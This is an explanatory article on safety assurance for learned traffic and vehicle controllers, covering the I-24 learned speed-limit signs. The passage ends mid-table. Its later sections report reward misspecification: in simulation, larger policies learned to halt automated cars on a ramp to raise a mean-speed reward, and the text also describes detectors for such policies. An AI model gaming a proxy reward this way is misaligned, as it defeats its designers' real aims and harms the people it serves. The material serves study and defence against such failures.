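# Assurance of learned optimisation components in traffic and vehicle control software

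## Control software, learned components and where their objectives sit

Traffic and vehicle control software determines, for example, how long a light stays green, what number a speed-limit sign shows and how hard an engine pulls. For decades engineers wrote its rules by hand, but some of it now contains learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. Training adjusts a component to raise or lower some quantity, called its objective, whether or not that quantity matches what the road authority, the car maker or the people on the road want. Assurance means giving well-founded reasons to believe that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For a learned component, those reasons have to cover the objective as well as the code around it.

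### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the situation, decision logic turns the measurement into an action, an actuator carries the action out, and the next measurement picks up the effect. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes much the same structure for autonomous machines in general.

At a road junction, the actuator is the set of lights. Motor1's *Do Traffic Lights Actually Know When You're Coming?* describes one of the oldest sensors, a loop of wire under the road near the stop line, whose electromagnetic properties change when the metal of a car passes over it. Many junctions have no sensor and follow a fixed schedule. Where there is a loop, the rules can still be short. To use invented but plausible numbers, a controller might hold the green for at least 7 seconds, add 3 seconds for each car that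 crosses the loop, and change when 3 seconds pass without a car, or after 40 seconds in any case. A reviewer can question each of those numbers, and the 40-second maximum limits how long this green can keep the side street waiting.

Cruise control is the same loop inside a car, many times a second. A sensor measures the speed $v$, the software subtracts it from the speed the driver set, and the difference $e = v_{set} - v$ determines the engine command $u$:

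$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau$$

The first term grows as the car falls further below its set speed. The second adds up small errors that persist, as on a long hill, until the engine corrects them. An engineer tunes the numbers $K_p$ and $K_i$. Adaptive cruise control adds a radar and another rule, which is to keep a gap of, for example, two seconds to the car in front.

Both controllers serve a purpose, so in a loose sense both have an objective. But their rules specify their behaviour directly, and a person can read them. A learned component replaces some of the decision logic with a function, usually a neural network, that has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers and no line that corresponds to "after 40 seconds in any case".

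### How training produces a component

In supervised learning, engineers collect pairs of inputs and correct answers, such as camera images with the label "stop sign". Training changes the network's numbers little by little to reduce its average error on the pairs, and this error is the objective. According to the National Academies, the data specify what correct functioning means, and the specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. They give the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that had a low error on its examples but turned out to rely on snow in the background.

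Imitation learning applies the same method to actions. The inputs are what a human driver or traffic operator observed, and the correct answers are what that person did. The objective measures closeness to the recorded actions and has no term for collisions. If the trained system drifts half a metre from where any recorded driver went, its training data contains no example of what it now observes, and its next error may be larger. Engineers call this difference between training and operating conditions distribution shift.

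Reinforcement learning needs no correct answers. At each step $t$ the controller receives a state $s_t$ (queue lengths and the current phase of the lights, for instance). A policy $\pi$, the function under training, maps the state to an action $a_t$: keep this green or change it. The traffic moves on, and the training program returns a number, the reward $r_t$. Over many trials, training alters the policy so as to raise the expected discounted sum of rewards:

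$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, so it is part of the objective, as the reward is. Suppose the reward is minus the number of queuing cars, a step lasts ten seconds and $\gamma$ is 0.95. A car that queues 200 seconds from now has about 36 per cent of the weight of a car that queues now. After ten minutes the weight is below 5 per cent. Preventing a jam that builds up slowly therefore adds little to the discounted sum that the policy is trained to maximise. A developer may have chosen 0.95 only because training ran smoothly with it.

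*IntelliLight* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) applied reinforcement learning to traffic signals, citing a night in Hangzhou when traffic on the main arteries moved at 28 kilometres an hour at 11 p.m. instead of the expected 40 to 45. Trial and error on live junctions would be slow and dangerous, so these policies usually learn in a simulator. This introduces another form of distribution shift, since simulated drivers don't behave exactly like real ones. The National Academies warn that reinforcement learning can find controllers for complex systems that are highly effective but still become unstable and crash.

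### Hazard, integrity level and assurance

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. Green lights for two conflicting streams of traffic are a hazard even if no car is near. Signal cabinets commonly contain a separate device that detects this state and switches the lights to flashing, so a timing component, learned or not, can hardly produce it. The component can still produce other hazards, such as a queue that grows back from an exit ramp onto the motorway, or a pedestrian who gives up waiting at a long red light and crosses.

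Engineers assign each function an integrity level, which grades the rigour it needs by how severe and how likely the harm from its failure would be. General industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, and car makers use the automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D defined in ISO 26262. Higher levels require more analysis, more testing and more independence between the people who build the function and the people who check it.

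As the National Academies describe it, safety engineering ordinarily begins with identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood and consequences. Engineers then devise safeguards, write safety requirements, build the system, verify and validate it, and monitor it in service. Verification checks whether they built the system correctly, and validation checks whether they built the right system. A learned policy that collects nearly all the available reward in every test has done well on verification, but no number of such tests can show whether the reward was the right one, which is a question of validation. An assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, should address both.

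### Where an objective can sit

An objective can sit in a reward function that engineers wrote, in a cost function they fitted to data, or in the trained network itself, as a goal that formed during training. These places differ mainly in what a reviewer could find there.

A written reward is a few lines of the training program. For a traffic signal, it might subtract 1 for each queuing car and 0.1 for each change of the lights. Anyone with access to the program can read the reward and ask why a change is penalised a tenth as much as a queuing car, and why pedestrians are missing. The reward is used only in training. Engineers install the trained policy at the roadside or in the car, while the reward stays with the developer, so a reviewer who inspects only the installed software will not find the objective there.

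A learned cost function, by contrast, usually travels with the product. Many vehicle planners generate a set of candidate paths several times a second, score each one and take the cheapest. In a simple version the cost of a path $\tau$ is a weighted sum,

$$c(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(\tau)$$

where each $\phi_i$ measures something about the path: clearance to the nearest car, sideways acceleration, lateness. Instead of choosing the weights $w_i$, engineers can fit them so that paths which human drivers really took come out cheap. Then nobody decided how much lateness is worth ten centimetres of clearance. The exchange rate came from the drivers in the data, along with their habits. If a neural network replaces the weighted sum, there is no list of weights to read either.

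A goal inside a network is harder to identify than a written reward. Suppose that in the training simulator the longest queue always formed on the northern approach. A policy that clears the longest queue and a policy that clears the northern approach would earn the same reward, so training would not favour either. They would behave differently the first time the longest queue formed on the southern approach. If the network had learned to clear the northern approach, the written reward would still be correct, and a reviewer would not find the wrong goal in any file. Some theorists also argue that a trained network may itself search over plans using its own objective, which they call mesa-optimisation. This concern is more speculative than a badly written reward, and a reviewer could investigate it only by examining the component's behaviour and internal computations.

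### Learned control in service in 2026

In the United States, a trained policy sets speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. Signal control is a more common use, and includes many of the systems that suppliers and police forces describe as AI. Shanghai's police told a press conference in January 2026 that they had a congestion model at 360 junctions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). In the Tees Valley in England, software forecasts jams on a digital copy of the road network and corrects the signal phases without an operator, Inc. Russia reports. Tokyo's police plan to put about 8,000 signals under AI control from April 2027 at the earliest, after trials that began in 2023, according to 오's *日도쿄, AI 신호등 전면 확대..."정체 줄이고 물류 효율 높인다*.

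Beijing has several pilots from different suppliers. In Haidian district, ZKBRAIN runs its system at 19 junctions. *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) describes how cameras feed a digital replica of vehicles and pedestrians, from which the software can generate 200 timing plans within 50 seconds; in congestion it lengthens a green light by 1 to 15 seconds. In Chaoyang district, Qianfang Technology equipped 62 junctions between June and late August 2026. Its representative told People's Daily Online, in *「AI交通警察」が管理する北京の道路で信号待ちが大幅減少* (2026), that five software agents handle coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. The diagnosis agent recognises 30 kinds of traffic condition, the optimisation agent produces a new timing plan, and the control agent applies it.

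The navigation company Amap launched another system at nearly 100 junctions on 16 November 2026. It needs no new cameras. Beijing Daily's *车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (2026) explains that the system estimates traffic from the users of Amap's navigation app and sends suggestions to the traffic police, who can then apply them. At least formally, then, a human authority decides whether the component's suggestions reach the lights. An Amap engineer told People's Daily Online for *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026) that adjustments are about 15 minutes apart outside rush hour and closer together during it. If every interval brought one suggestion per junction, the police would receive nearly 400 an hour even outside rush hour, too many to examine each one carefully.

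It is not always clear how much of these systems is learned. Recognising vehicles on camera almost certainly takes a trained network, but the logic that sets the timings may be a conventional optimiser. In *Тушинские светофоры возьмутся за ум*, Савина quotes experts who disagree about a planned pilot in Moscow's Tushino district. One supposes that the system's "brain" learned from large numbers of recorded traffic situations, while another denies that it is artificial intelligence and calls it well-tuned algorithms of a kind about twenty years old. An assessor could not rely on the supplier's label and would have to ask which parts were trained, and on what data.

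Almost all the figures for gains come from organisations that run or sell the systems. Shanghai's police claim a 12.9 per cent rise in average speed, and the Tees Valley authority claims to have saved 5,000 hours of delay in a year at six congested junctions. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that speeds rose by about 21 per cent and a congestion index fell by about 19 per cent at 13 of the Haidian junctions, but it gives no period of comparison. People's Daily Online reports that a round trip past 58 signals on Chaoyang Road at quiet hours used to involve 18 or 19 stops at red and now involves 7 or 8. The morning after Amap's system launched, Beijing Daily reported a 19.4 per cent fall in average stopping time and a 19 per cent gain in an undefined "efficiency". Both figures must describe a trial before the launch.

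*Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026), a case study of another Beijing district, Tongzhou, reports that average speeds rose 15.6 per cent and travel times on main roads fell 32.5 per cent. It appeared under a United Nations initiative, but two of its four lead authors work for Beijing municipal bodies, so it is less of an outside assessment than it looks. Zhang, An and colleagues also acknowledge that the system needs more complete data and more flexibility in special situations, which a safety assessor would want to examine first. The closest to an independent finding comes from an academic study that did not test these pilots. *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) covered China's 100 most congested cities and found that adaptive signals cut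 trip times by 11 per cent at peak hours and 8 per cent outside them. These results make the direction of the operators' claims believable, but they are well below the operators' larger figures and measure trip times, not injuries.

None of the accounts of the Beijing pilots states the objective. Gong mentions "proprietary algorithms" and the aims of less waiting and more throughput. Yet software that generates 200 plans and applies one must rank them, and the ranking rule is an objective. People's Daily Online illustrates Amap's system with a signal cycle of 100 seconds. When traffic is equal in both directions, each direction gets 50 seconds of green. If the traffic shifts to 80 against 20, the green time is split in the same ratio, which the article says makes the junction most efficient.

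Whether a green split is efficient depends on the measure. If cars arrive evenly, and we ignore the time that queues take to clear and the pause between greens, a driver who faces $r$ seconds of red in a 100-second cycle waits $r^2/200$ seconds on average. With an equal split, the average wait is 12.5 seconds on both roads. With the 80/20 split, drivers on the busy road wait 2 seconds on average and drivers on the side road 32, and the average over all drivers falls to 8. No other split gives a lower average, so the illustration fits an objective of minimising mean waiting time per vehicle. If the objective were to minimise the longest average wait on either road, the equal split would be best. Neither calculation includes pedestrians. Those who cross the busy road usually walk during the side road's green, which the 80/20 split shortens from 50 seconds to 20.

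## Learned speed-limit signs and cruise control on Interstate 24

Interstate 24 carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day south-east of Nashville, and its morning rush-hour traffic moves in stop-and-go waves. The danger is at the tail of each queue, where drivers at motorway speed meet stationary cars. As a partial remedy, variable speed-limit signs on gantries upstream of the queue show successively lower limits, such as 60, 50, 40 and 30, so that drivers slow down before they can see the queue.

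Road authorities have used variable speed-limit signs since the 1960s, nearly always with hand-written rules. On 8 March 2024 the Tennessee Department of Transportation began using a learned policy to set the limits shown on 67 gantries along 17 miles of Interstate 24. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first field deployment of its kind. The team trained the policy at Vanderbilt University and has published the control program, so an outsider can trace a decision from the sensor to the sign.

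### From the radar to the sign

About 60 roadside radar units measure the speed of traffic and its occupancy, the share of time for which vehicles cover the detection zone. For each sign, the policy receives five numbers: speed and occupancy at the sensor assigned to that sign, speed and occupancy at the next sensor upstream, and the limit already selected for the next sign downstream, which drivers will pass next. It outputs a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles an hour. Every sign uses a copy of the same neural network, and researchers call each copy an agent. Every 30 seconds, the program runs the agents one after another, starting at the downstream end of the road so that the next sign's limit is available to each agent.

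The surrounding software is conventional. The policy runs inside a decision-support program written in Python. This program exchanges messages with SmartWay CS, which the traffic management centre uses to run its roads. SmartWay CS supplies traffic data and incident records, checks that the limits it receives meet all constraints, and posts them on the gantries. Operators at the centre can also lower the maximum limit, for example during roadworks.

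### The reward and its weights

The reward appears in an earlier paper, by Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*. After each step, every agent receives a weighted sum of three terms:

$$r = 0.2\, r_{adapt} + 0.3\, r_{safety} + 0.5\, r_{mobility}$$

The adaptability term is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 miles an hour or less and the sign shows anything but 30. Otherwise it is zero.

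The safety term compares the sign with the next one downstream. US rules allow a drop of at most 10 miles an hour between successive signs that slow traffic down. If the drop is larger, the term is −2 for every 10 miles an hour of the drop, so a 70 followed by a 30 scores −8. An agent earns a positive reward for posting 50 before a 40, 60 before a 50, or 70 before a 60 or another 70, which in each case is the highest limit the rule allows. If the next sign shows 30, both 30 and 40 score zero.

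The mobility term depends on the measured speed of traffic $v$, capped at 70:

$$r_{mobility} = \frac{e^{v/70} - 1}{e - 1}$$

It rises from 0 for stationary traffic to 1 at 70 miles an hour.

Mobility has the largest weight, but the weights alone do not show how much each term counts, because the terms have different scales. After weighting, the mobility term can never exceed 0.5, and the difference between traffic at 30 and traffic at 70 is worth about 0.34. A single wrong number on a sign in congestion incurs a penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2, nearly six times as much. A reviewer would therefore need the formulas as well as the weights, and would also want to know how the weights were chosen. Zhang and colleagues searched over settings and kept the combination that performed well in simulation. As with weights fitted to human driving, nobody had to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction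 in risk.

The safety term is a proxy calculated only from the speed limits shown on the signs. It does not include crashes, hard braking or the distance between cars, and it could reach its highest value even if every driver ignored the signs. This choice is defensible because crashes are too rare to train on and a gradual series of limits is a reasonable way to prevent them. However, a high safety reward in training is evidence only about the limits displayed, not about how safely people drive.

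Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2024) published the work again in the journal IEEE Access, in *MARVEL*, and the 2025 paper refers readers to the earlier work for the formulas and weights. An assessor would have to establish which version of the reward was used to train the policy that now runs on the road.

### Training on seven simulated miles

The researchers trained eight agents in TransModeler, a commercial traffic simulator, on a seven-mile model of the westbound carriageway. A busy on-ramp caused the congestion. In the first hour 1,850 vehicles per lane entered the road, and in the second hour half as many, so the jam formed and then cleared. The researchers expected low compliance on the real road, so they had only 5 per cent of the simulated drivers obey the signs. Training took about twelve and a half hours on an ordinary desktop computer. Each run simulated two hours in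 120 one-minute steps. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, so a reward an hour away counted for about 55 per cent as much as an immediate one.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile road with 34 signs. They report that it improved safety, measured as less variation in speed between neighbouring sensors, by 63.4 per cent compared with no control. They also report 58.6 per cent better mobility than under the rule-based algorithm then in use on I-24. The mobility figure matches the scenario in which half the drivers obeyed. With 5 per cent compliance, the longest queue was only about 14 per cent shorter than under the rule-based algorithm. In every scenario, the queues were shortest with no signs. The researchers expected this because lower limits could not increase the road's capacity in their simulator.

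In the same tests, the researchers compared their preferred policy with a second one trained on the same reward but with a different learning algorithm, in which each agent estimated its future reward from its own observations alone. In the 5 per cent scenario, the second policy failed to show 30 in slow traffic about 55 times per run, against about 19 for the preferred policy. Even a careful review of the reward would not have revealed this difference, because the reward was the same for both.

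The real road differed from the simulated one. In training, each sensor averaged its readings over 60 seconds and the agents acted once a minute, whereas on I-24 the readings cover 90 seconds and the signs can change every 30 seconds. Several sensors may lie between two real signs, and a hand-written rule selects the most critical sensor. The simulation produced no distinct stop-and-go waves, which are normal on I-24 in the morning. It also gave every sign a maximum of 70 mph, although six gantries in each direction have a lower maximum.

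Castro and Barbour (2025) explain in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* that the team had meant to develop its algorithms on data from the road, but supply problems delayed the gantries and radar until June 2023. They add that the system no longer needs the simulator and is "now learning from real-world scenarios and data inputs". The researchers, however, report that they took a finished policy from the simulator and installed it, and *MARVEL* lists training on road data as future work. The difference is important for assurance because evidence about a fixed policy no longer applies once the policy changes.

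### The mask and the guards, in order

The penalty for steep drops in the speed limit made them rare in simulation, but policies still produced up to two per three-hour run on average. The researchers therefore added an action mask. Before the program selects a limit, the mask removes any that is more than 10 miles an hour above the limit on the next sign downstream.

The next step is speed matching, which keeps posted limits close to the real speed of traffic so that the traffic centre can explain them to motorists. If the policy selects 30, the guard replaces it with the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of ten, but never more than 10 above the downstream sign. If the policy selects 70 and occupancy is high, the guard also substitutes the rounded-up speed. It leaves outputs of 40, 50 and 60 unchanged.

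This guard partly contradicts the reward. When traffic was moving at 33 miles an hour in training, the adaptability term penalised every output except 30, so a well-trained policy selects 30. The installed guard rounds 33 up and posts 40. The same conflict occurs at other speeds between 30 and 35. The harm is probably small, but neither the reward nor the guard looks wrong when read alone.

The third step cuts any limit above the legal maximum of its section, which is 65 or 55 in some places. The last step removes what the researchers call a bounce of order one, a single sign whose limit is higher than the limits on either side.

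In an invented example of these steps, a driver passes five signs in order from A to E. Sign E is the last on the corridor and has a legal maximum of 55. Occupancy is high at D.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured speed of traffic | 52 | 33 | 58 | 47 | 66 |
| Policy's output without the mask | 50 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| With the mask | 50 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| After speed matching | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
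| After the legal maximum | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| After bounce removal, 2025 rule | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| After bounce removal, 2024 rule | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 55 |

The program completes the mask and speed matching for E, then for D, and so on back to A. At C the mask removes 70 because speed matching has just cut D to 50. The order also matters for the later cut at E from 70 to 55. If D had stayed at 70, that cut would have left a drop of 15, which the mask could not have prevented because it ran before the cut. SmartWay CS checks the limits once more before it posts them. Whether the rule on gradual drops covers a permanently lower limit is a legal question.

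The last two rows of the table differ because the published descriptions differ. In the first account of the deployment, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replace the isolated high limit with the minimum of its two neighbours, but in 2025 they use the maximum. For the row [30, 60, 50], the minimum gives [30, 30, 50], so drivers stay at 30 for another half mile. The maximum gives [30, 50, 50], which lets them speed up at once. The minimum may post a limit far below the speed of traffic, even though it looks more cautious. No later guard compares the posted limit with the speed of traffic.

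Using the minimum can also fail to remove an isolated high limit. Suppose the row is [30, 60, 50, 40] and the program examines every group of three signs, starting downstream. It leaves the 50 alone because a 60 stands before it, and then corrects the 60. With the minimum, the row becomes [30, 30, 50, 40], and the 50 is now higher than both its neighbours in a place the program has already examined. With the maximum, the row becomes [30, 50, 50, 40], which has no isolated high limit. The researchers may have changed the rule for this reason, or one of the papers may contain a mistake. The published code would resolve the question, but an assessor who worked from only one of the papers would have no reason to check it.

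### How often the guards step in

Zhang and colleagues counted 34 million decisions between March and September 2024 and recorded how often the policy's output reached the road without correction:

| | All signs | Signs with a maximum of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, whole day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

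The widely repeated figure of 98 per cent is the highest of the eight. It excludes gantries with maximum limits below 70, where the policy keeps selecting 70 in light traffic and the guard keeps lowering it. It also covers the whole day, and traffic flows freely for most of that time, when almost any controller would show 70. During the eastbound peak, when the signs are most needed, the guards changed more than one in eight decisions even at the gantries the figure includes, mostly because of speed matching. Decisions count as the policy's own even when the mask had limited its options.

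*AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, a notice on the research site CPS-VO, describes the figure as "98% effectiveness", but it measures agreement between the policy and three hand-written rules. The notice also highlights 70 million decisions in a year, which is about what 67 signs produce if they decide every 30 seconds for 365 days.

### Releases and tests on live data

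Before the launch, the policy ran for more than two months on live sensor data in an open-loop test, meaning that its outputs did not control the signs and so had no effect on traffic. When a crash stopped traffic at about 9:10 a.m. on 8 January 2024, the policy responded reasonably, although its training had included no such event. An open-loop test can reveal absurd outputs, but it can't show how drivers would respond to them.

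Each new version of the software goes through a development stage and then about a month of observation at Vanderbilt. Next, the transport department connects it to SmartWay CS and works through a checklist of responses. The new version starts controlling the road's speed-limit signs only after that, and a copy at Vanderbilt monitors it. By December 2024 the team had put 16 releases through this process.

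That is a respectable procedure, and more than many research systems get. But when the open-loop tests showed unsatisfactory behaviour, Zhang and colleagues refined the mask and the guards. Their diagram of the process has no arrow from the tests back to the reward. Each fault found this way adds to or adjusts the hand-written rules around the policy, while the reward that produced the fault stays the same.

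### Warnings and response times

To measure how often the signs warned drivers of slow traffic, the researchers used I-24 MOTION, a 4.2-mile stretch of the same road where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. They used the camera data to reconstruct the journeys of virtual cars on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. If a virtual car slowed to below 30 miles an hour between two gantries, the first gantry should have shown 30 as the car passed under it. The learned system did this in 88.6 per cent of cases and the older rule-based algorithm in 74.4 per cent. Their false-warning rates were 1.6 and 1.7 per cent respectively.

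This is the best evidence in favour of the learned policy itself, because both algorithms received the same sensor readings on the same mornings. However, only the learned policy controlled the signs, so the older algorithm had to respond to traffic that the learned policy had helped to shape. Also, a success means only that the sign showed 30, whether or not drivers slowed down, and showing 30 is close to what the adaptability term had trained the policy to do.

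The choice of sensor affected the results almost as much as the choice of algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues measured the learned policy's success rate with the same roadside radar that supplies its input, they got 98.0 per cent, which was over nine percentage points too high. When they gave the same policy averaged camera data as input instead, its true success rate rose to 94.0 per cent.

The response-time comparison used 546 unexpected jams from January to June 2024. The learned policy lowered a limit within a minute on average, while the rule-based algorithm took 2.15 minutes and the traffic centre's own record began more than nine minutes after the jam. Some staff now treat an unexpected change on the signs as an alarm and turn the cameras to the spot. This is useful, but the policy was not trained to serve as an alarm.

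### What the crash figures can credit

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the speed-limit system cut the crash rate by 26 per cent and the rate of secondary crashes, those that follow from an earlier one, by 50 per cent. The analysis compares the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 with the year after. It counts crashes in the traffic centre's records that coincided with an unexpected jam. The researchers divided these crashes by whether the nearest sign was active, meaning set below its maximum speed. For the earlier year, when there were no signs, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to see whether a sign would have been active.

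With active signs, crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, or 14 per cent. With inactive signs, they rose from 23.6 to 26.5, or 12 per cent. The figure of 26 per cent equals the difference between these two changes, so the researchers may have treated the inactive periods as a comparison group. Comparing ratios instead would give a reduction of about 24 per cent. Across both groups, crashes totalled 42.0 a month before and 42.3 after.

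Because the total number of crashes stayed flat, the result depends heavily on how crashes are divided between times when the signs were active and inactive. If the real signs were active slightly less often than the reconstruction assumed for the year before, some crashes would be counted as inactive instead of active without any being prevented. The comparison with other roads is more reassuring. According to Castro and Barbour, total crashes over the same period rose by about 19 per cent on I-65 south of Nashville and 9 per cent on I-40 to the east, although traffic grew less there than on I-24. The traffic centre also got better at detecting incidents, which would inflate the later count. It is therefore plausible that something on I-24 prevented crashes.

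The analysis by Zhang and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the learned policy from that of the hand-written rules it replaced. The policy took over the signs on 8 March 2024 and ran them for 104 of the 366 days in the year after the launch, which ended on 19 June 2024. The rules ran them for the rest, and the analysis combined the two periods to enlarge the sample. Other changes in the corridor also make the effect of the speed-limit signs harder to isolate. Signs that can close individual lanes went live on the same day as the speed limits, according to the timeline of I-24 MOTION, and the U.S. Department of Transportation lists emergency pull-offs, longer ramps and new traffic signals among the other measures between 2018 and 2025. Secondary crashes fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, but this may be because the state also cleared incidents about 20 per cent faster, which leaves less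 time for a second car to hit the queue. The results can be attributed to the improved corridor as a whole and, with less confidence, to the signs.

Castro and Barbour divide police crash records by phase and compare each phase with the same months of 2021 and 2022. In the first three months of the new signs, before the decision-support program took over, primary crashes fell by 18 per cent. They fell by 1 per cent under that program's hand-written rules, from September 2023 to February 2024, and by 16 per cent under the learned policy, from March to December 2024. Rear-end collisions fell by 23 per cent under the learned policy, from 662 to 510, which is encouraging because queue warnings ought to prevent such collisions. But the largest fall in primary crashes came in the first phase, which had no learned component, and the phases cover different seasons.

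In the learned phase, serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30, which raised the estimated cost of crashes by 14 per cent, but the rise could easily be chance. The average westbound journey took 7 per cent longer, with about 8 per cent more traffic on the road.

Later accounts of the result tend to omit these qualifications. The title of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) gives a 14 per cent reduction in crashes on the corridor, without the condition that the signs were active. For I-95 in Virginia, the Department's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports 22 per cent lower rates of fatal and injury crashes and 9 per cent lower rates of rear-end crashes, so a result of this size is not unique to the Tennessee software.

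### A hundred cars in November 2022

Sixteen months before the policy began controlling the signs, researchers tested learned control inside cars on the same road. The CIRCLES Consortium, a federally funded group of four universities, ran the experiment from 14 to 18 November 2022 with Nissan and the Tennessee transport department. It used 100 Nissan Rogues fitted with an AI cruise control that adjusted their speed to the surrounding traffic (Vanderbilt University, 2023).

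The signs warn drivers about a stop-and-go wave, while a traffic-smoothing car can weaken the wave. These waves grow because each driver brakes a little later and harder than the driver in front. A car that leaves more room and keeps a steadier speed can brake more gently, so the cars behind it brake less.

In the preliminary results, one equipped car influenced the speed and driving of up to 20 others. If none of these groups overlapped, 100 cars could influence up to 2,000, on a road that carries over 160,000 vehicles a day. Influencing other cars does not by itself show a saving in fuel or time. Five days are also too short to reveal anything about safety, since about seven crashes would be expected in that time anyway, at the rate of 42 a month in the later analysis.

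As with the signs, the designers of such a controller must decide whose benefit the reward should measure. Rewarding only the car's own fuel economy gives the policy no incentive to help the cars behind, while rewarding the whole platoon's fuel economy may slow the car's own passengers down. Rewarding steady speed is even riskier, because a car could score almost perfectly by crawling along far behind the one in front while other drivers cut into the gap or brake behind it. A guard that enforces a minimum distance, as ordinary adaptive cruise control does, would protect against a rear-end collision with the car ahead but would not prevent the crawling.

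## When the written reward asks for the wrong thing

If a cruise controller's reward counts only steady speed, the controller can learn to crawl, which satisfies the written reward but isn't what its designers want. Researchers call this mismatch "reward misspecification". It usually begins when designers reward a proxy for their real objective. For example, a driver's commute time is unknown until the trip ends, but speed is available at every step, so a designer rewards speed and expects shorter trips to follow. Goal misgeneralisation is a different fault, in which the reward is right but the network still learns the wrong goal.

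### The car that never merges

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a highway that cars join from an on-ramp. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. A learned policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars, based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. The designers want short commutes and little acceleration. In one version of the task, the reward replaces commute time with the mean speed of all cars.

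Some invented numbers show where the two measures part. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and 2 automated cars are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, everyone slows down a little and all 22 cars travel at 25 metres per second. If the ramp cars stop, the highway cars keep going at 30 metres per second and the mean speed is

$$\frac{20 \times 30 + 2 \times 0}{22} \approx 27.3$$

The reward is therefore higher when the ramp cars stand still. If they merge, every car takes 120 seconds to travel a three-kilometre stretch. Blocking the ramp cuts this to 100 seconds for 20 cars, but the two ramp cars never arrive.

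A stationary car can lower the mean speed only by a fixed amount, however long it waits, but its commute time grows without limit. At the same speeds, blocking scores higher than merging only when fewer than four cars are waiting on the ramp. With five, the mean speed falls to 24 metres per second and merging scores higher.

In the simulation, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp, which earned more reward than merging but made average commutes much longer.

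### Errors of weight, concept and scope

Pan and colleagues sort such mistakes into three kinds. In a weighting error, the reward contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. In a conceptual error, which they call ontological, the reward uses the wrong quantity to represent what the designers want, such as mean speed to represent short commutes. In a scope error, the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

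They tried four faulty rewards in traffic, on the merge and on a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then one:

| Fault in the reward | Kind | Did the designers' real objective suffer? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on acceleration too small | Weight | No | No |
| Penalty on lane changes too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Mean speed in place of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
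| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

As the harmless case shows, a reviewer who finds a wrong weight cannot tell from that alone whether the policy will behave badly. The study also covered pandemic rules, insulin doses and a video game, and five of its nine faulty rewards worsened performance on the real objective.

The last column shows what happened as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in a network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task. In four of the nine cases, three of them in traffic, the real objective dropped sharply at a certain size, where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour, such as blocking the ramp. A developer who extrapolated from tests of small networks would not have predicted this drop.

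The precision of the controls mattered as well as the size of the network. In a separate traffic test, the same network was allowed to choose acceleration in finer steps. The reward stayed roughly constant, but performance on the real objective got worse. An engineer would normally regard finer control as an improvement and might not repeat the safety tests after making the change.

These results come from simulations with simple driver models. A real driver stuck behind a stopped car on a ramp would eventually honk, drive round it or call the police. The experiments show that training can produce such behaviour and that a better optimiser may reach it sooner, but not how often it would occur on roads.

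### Detecting an aberrant policy

Because the drop can come without warning, Pan and colleagues also asked whether software could recognise a bad policy without access to the real objective. Their detectors start from a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network whose behaviour people have accepted. A detector runs the unknown policy in the simulator and, at every tenth step, measures the distance between the two policies' probability distributions over possible accelerations, using either the Jensen-Shannon or the Hellinger formula. The mean or range of these distances over the run becomes the policy's score, and a high score marks it as suspect.

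The percentages below give the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task and fault | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, weight | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
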